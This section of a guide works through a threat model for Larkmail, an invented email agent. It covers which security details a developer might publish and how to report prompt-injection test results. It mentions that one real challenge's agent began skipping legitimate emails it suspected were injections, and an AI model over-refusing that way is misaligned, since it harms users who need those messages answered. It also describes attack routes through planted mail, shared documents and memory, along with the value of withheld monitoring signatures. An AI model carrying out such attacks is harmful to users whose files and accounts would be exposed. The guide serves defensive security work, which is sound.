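This section works through the threat model of Larkmail, a fictional email agent for small companies, to show which parts a developer could publish and which it should withhold. All details about Larkmail are invented, but figures from real tests are credited to whoever reported them.

Larkmail 3.2 reads a user's mailbox, searches folders the user has selected and sends replies from the user's account. It works on request and goes through new mail once an hour. It keeps notes between tasks. It runs on its developer's servers and uses another company's language model.

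### The public threat model

**Assets.** The user's mail, the files in the selected folders, the agent's notes, and the ability to write in the user's name.

**Attackers.** Larkmail's developer identifies four attackers by their access:

- a stranger who knows the user's email address
- a criminal who has taken over the account of someone the user knows
- an outsider who can put documents in a folder shared with the user
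- a colleague with a Larkmail account at the same company

The attacker in research on email agents is usually a stranger. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a study of attacks on real email agents, assumes an attacker who knows only the victim's address and controls only the content of the emails they send. How much harm this attacker can do depends on the agent's permissions.

**Assumptions.** Any text the model reads may hijack it. Nobody else controls the user's computer, mailbox or mail server. The company's administrators are honest. Users look at the recipients and attachments before they approve a message, though this assumption is the least likely to hold.

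The agent has four trust boundaries: between incoming mail and the model, between shared files and the model, between the model and the sending tool, and between one user's data and another's. A filter guards the first two but misses some attacks. Ordinary code enforces the other two. It holds any message that leaves the company or carries an attachment until the user approves it in a window that shows every address and file name. Text-only messages to colleagues go out without approval.

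**Threats.** All figures in the table are invented.

| Threat | Attacker | Defences | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A planted email makes the agent send files to an outsider | Stranger | Filter, approval | Users approved 5% of such messages in a test |
| 2. A planted email makes the agent send a colleague false bank details | Stranger | Filter | High, because the message needs no approval |
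| 3. Text in a shared document hijacks the agent | Outsider with a shared folder | Filter, approval | The filter stops 96% of attacks in documents, compared with 99% in email |
| 4. Planted text enters the agent's notes and takes effect weeks later | Stranger | Code blocks new notes once the agent has opened mail or files during a task | Users can still save planted text themselves |
| 5. The agent shows one employee another's files | Colleague | Code checks each search against the employee's own permissions | Folders that someone has shared too widely stay exposed |
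| 6. A message in a real conversation asks for a confidential file | Criminal with a contact's account | Approval | High, because the request looks normal |
| 7. A flood of mail makes the agent miss real messages | Stranger | A limit for each sender | Many senders together can delay the agent by hours |
| 8. Nobody can tell whether the user or the agent sent a message | Colleague who denies approving it | A log of each message, its approver and the mail the agent had read | The log lasts only 90 days |

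Larkmail's threat model excludes attackers who control the user's computer or mailbox, dishonest administrators, and misleading summaries that trigger no action. The developer doesn't vouch for MCP servers that a company connects, but it accepts reports of any message sent without a required approval, whatever route the attack took.

Existing tests cover versions of two of the less obvious threats. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests the fourth threat on a simulated email assistant with long-term memory. An attack counts as successful only if the assistant emails the attacker all the personal information in a message from the user.

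The seventh threat appeared by accident in the public challenge that Willison discussed, in which strangers tried to make an OpenClaw agent reveal a secret. Irarrázaval (2026), who ran the challenge, reports in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that none of the first 4,000 emails succeeded. But after a few hundred attacks the agent began to skip emails it classified as probable injections, Irarrázaval had to restart it several times, and Google suspended the account. A company that depends on its agent to answer customers would consider these serious failures.

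### Which items to publish

The developer's internal version contains more than the public one. The table applies the rule that a developer should withhold a detail only if customers don't need it to protect themselves and it would help attackers.

| Item | What a buyer learns | What an attacker learns | Would a few hours of probing reveal it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read and do | Which access to grant | What to aim for | Yes | Publish in full |
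| Text-only messages to colleagues skip approval | Whether to require approval for these too | Which action has only one defence | Yes | Publish in full |
| The filter's results, by number of attempts | How far to rely on it | Roughly how many attempts to plan for | Roughly | Publish in full |
| The exclusion of connected MCP servers | That the company must check them itself | Where the developer promises least | No | Publish in full |
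| How long the log lasts | How soon to investigate | How long to wait before evidence disappears | No | Publish in full |
| The language model's name and version | Whether a newly reported weakness applies | Which model to practise on | Often | Publish in full |
| How the filter works | That a separate model scans mail and documents | That there is a second model to fool | Partly | Publish in summary |
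| How staff detect attacks in progress | That someone may notice repeated attempts | That repeated attempts are risky | Partly | Publish in summary |
| Monitoring signatures, the exact patterns that raise an alert | Nothing it can act on | How to avoid an alert | No | Withhold |
| The exact score at which the filter blocks a message | Nothing it can act on | How far to adjust an attack | No | Withhold |
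| Test emails that got past the filter | Little beyond the success rate | Working attacks | No | Withhold |
| An unpatched flaw: the approval window hides all but the first 20 addresses | Not to approve messages with long recipient lists | How to hide a recipient | Perhaps | Withhold until fixed |

A cautious developer would probably object most to publishing the second item, because it directs attackers to an action with only one defence. But an attacker can open a trial account, ask the agent to write to a second account at the same company and see within minutes that no approval window appears. Buyers could run the same test, though few would think of it. Once they know about the gap, they can switch on approval for all messages, which adds 30 prompts per user each day (an invented figure).

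Knowing whether probing would reveal an item isn't enough to decide whether to publish it. Probing wouldn't reveal that the log is kept for only 90 days, and an attacker could use that fact to time a slow attack. But a company that learns about the limit can copy the log elsewhere, which removes the attacker's advantage.

The unpatched flaw is the only one of the twelve items that customers need to know about to protect themselves and that would also show attackers a specific way around a defence. Mavaddat's dilemma, that a useful threat model is too sensitive to share and a safe one rarely helps, therefore applies only to that item, though an invented example can't show how common such items are in practice. Larkmail's developer can avoid the dilemma by immediately blocking messages to more than 20 recipients, without giving the reason, and disclosing the flaw once it has fixed the window.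 Without the block, the published claim that the window shows every address would be false. If the developer couldn't block such messages, it should tell customers to avoid long recipient lists, even though attackers might guess why.

OpenAI draws a similar line for dots, its always-on agents, which handle email among other things. It published a summary of its internal report on their safeguards and left out details that attackers might use. Its tests also bear on whether approval rules are safe to disclose, because knowing them was not enough for an automated attacker to get past the agents. The attacker received the agents' confirmation policy, which contains the rules for when they must ask the user, and their tool specifications. None of its 2,638 attempts to refine a malicious email succeeded. However, OpenAI didn't report a comparison with an attacker that lacked this information,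 and its human testers did find weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures.

### Reporting a defence that works part of the time

Larkmail's filter stops an invented 99% of injected emails. A buyer could easily take this to mean that the problem is nearly solved. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 gets through is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87$$

The entry in the threat model therefore has to include the number of attempts and explain what the next control still blocks. It could read as follows, with invented figures throughout:

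> **Filter for incoming mail.** On November 24, 2026, we tested version 3.2 with 2,000 injected emails, each worded differently. The filter stopped 99%. At that rate, someone who sends 200 such emails has about an 87% chance of getting at least one past it. That email could make the agent write to a colleague, but the agent could not write to an outsider or attach a file unless the user approved the message. In a separate test, users approved 5% of these messages.

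With both figures, a buyer can estimate the combined protection. If the agent obeys every email that gets past the filter, and users are equally likely to approve each resulting message, an attempt to send a file to an outsider succeeds 0.05% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.01\times 0.05)^{200}\approx 0.10$$

Approval reduces the risk for outside messages from 87% to about 10%, but doesn't reduce it for text-only messages to colleagues. The 10% estimate is probably too low, because an email that looks ordinary enough to pass the filter may also cause the agent to write a message that looks ordinary to the user.

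Assuming that attempts are independent can make an estimate too high or too low. When Gray Swan's first automated attacker targeted Fable 5.1 with detectors on, 2.05% of its attempts succeeded, according to Anthropic. At that rate, 200 independent attempts per scenario would have broken about 39 of the 40 coding scenarios, but only 18 broke. A developer should therefore report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios that broke.

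The opposite error is to treat identical emails as independent attempts. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. A filter that misses one copy will probably miss the others, so with a 1% failure rate, nearly all or nearly none of the copies are likely to get through, rather than about ten. Larkmail's entry therefore specifies that each test email had different wording.

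The entry should also state that code enforces the approval, since an instruction to the model is less reliable. OpenAI tested such instructions on ambiguous workplace tasks, not on prompt injections. A confirmation policy reduced unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%. The newer GPT-6 Astra leaked data at a rate of 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

A result of zero also needs context. OpenAI sent dots 100 batches of 500 emails, each including 166 attacks, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If the emails were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.02%. But emails in one batch can influence each other, because an agent that notices many attacks may become more careful than it would be with a single malicious email. After about 500 emails, Irarrázaval's agent wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise".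 Counting whole batches is safer, and zero failures in 100 batches is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% per batch. OpenAI partly addressed the influence of earlier attacks in the test with 2,638 attempts, where the agent saw none.

The developer should also disclose who the attackers were, because readers can't tell from "zero successes in 4,000 attempts" how persistent they were. Irarrázaval thinks that most people in his challenge tried once, and that someone who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous.

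### Preparing the document

Kohnfelder and Shostack's steps would turn Larkmail's internal threat model, an invented 30-page document with 41 entries, into the public version:

1. **Collect.** The team gathers the internal threat model, the latest test reports and the help page on permissions. It links to the help page instead of repeating it.
2. **Adjust the detail.** It merges the 41 entries into eight threats. Nine entries concerned different ways of hiding text in an email, and a buyer needs only one.
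3. **Remove.** It deletes staff names, ticket links, internal package names and the items marked "withhold". It also drops the threats from a link-preview feature that Larkmail no longer has. Kohnfelder and Shostack consider it optional to keep threats that a redesign has eliminated.
4. **Add context.** Insiders know what the agent's notes are and when it writes them. The team adds two sentences for everyone else.
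5. **Review.** An engineer who did not write the draft reads it as an attacker would, and two customers read it as buyers. The engineer looks for gaps as well as secrets, because omitting a real threat that has no defence gives attackers a hint. Omitting one that the product does handle makes the developer look careless.
6. **Sign off.** The head of engineering confirms that each statement matches version 3.2. A lawyer checks for promises the company can't keep, and any change to a threat or exclusion goes back to the engineers.

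The last rule matters because a lawyer could easily change "users approved 5% of these messages" to "users retain full control". Both statements are defensible, but a buyer would learn only from the first that staff need training.

### When to update it

Most of the triggers below follow Kohnfelder and Shostack's list. Their list does not include a change of model, which may be the most important trigger for an agent.

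| Trigger | Example for Larkmail (invented) | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its settings change | The supplier replaces the model | Repeat the injection tests, even if no permission has changed |
| The agent gains a tool | It can send calendar invitations | Whether approval covers invitations, and threats 1, 2 and 4 |
| The agent reads a new kind of text | It reads voicemail transcripts | Whether anyone has tested the filter on them |
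| An attack succeeds, on Larkmail or a similar product | A rival's agent leaks files through shared documents | Whether the same attack works here |
| Users behave differently than expected | Most approve messages within two seconds | The assumption that they look first |
| Readers misunderstand an entry | Several customers ask the same question | The wording |
| Six months pass without any other trigger | No changes since June | Everything |

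A developer may not notice that its model or settings have changed. In Anthropic's browser tests of Fable 5.1 without extra safeguards, 21 of the 29 successful attacks occurred in sessions that had switched to an older model partway through. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had run with extended reasoning on, because a default in Anthropic's service had changed. Larkmail's developer should therefore record which model answered each test and with which settings, and ask its supplier to announce changes to either.

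Readers also need to see what has changed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra begins with a dated change log, which listed six changes within four weeks of publication, including corrected results. Larkmail's developer could keep a similar log, with one line per change, such as "January 12, 2027: added calendar invitations, which need approval if they go outside the company".

### A vague version of the same document

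Larkmail's developer could instead publish this:

> Larkmail takes the security of your data seriously. Our multi-layered safeguards help protect against prompt injection and other emerging threats. We test our defences regularly and improve them continuously. Customers are responsible for configuring Larkmail to suit their needs.

A lawyer would approve this threat model because every sentence is either true or too vague to be false, but a buyer couldn't learn from it which messages need approval, how often the filter fails or what happens to text in shared documents. Mavaddat warns that threat models this generic risk becoming marketing material.

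Replacing the product's name with a competitor's is a better way to tell the two versions apart than comparing their length, because a company can write 20 vague pages. The swap would make most of the detailed version false but leave the vague one true. W3C considers a threat model to be always tied to the components of a specific system, and its guide describes the diagram as often the most critical part. A reader should be able to draw Larkmail's four trust boundaries from the detailed version, but could not draw any of them from the vague one.

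Readers can also check a threat model for unflattering details. OpenClaw admits gaps in its marketplace's scanning and rates the effectiveness of each control there. It rates one control, a mandatory description file, as having "low security value", which a company that wanted only to impress buyers would have left out.

Specific statements can still be wrong, but a buyer can test some of them. With a trial account, a buyer could ask Larkmail to send a file to an outside address and check that the approval window appears with the right address and file name. If Larkmail sends the file without approval, the buyer has found a serious flaw before signing a contract, and the developer will have to correct its published statement.
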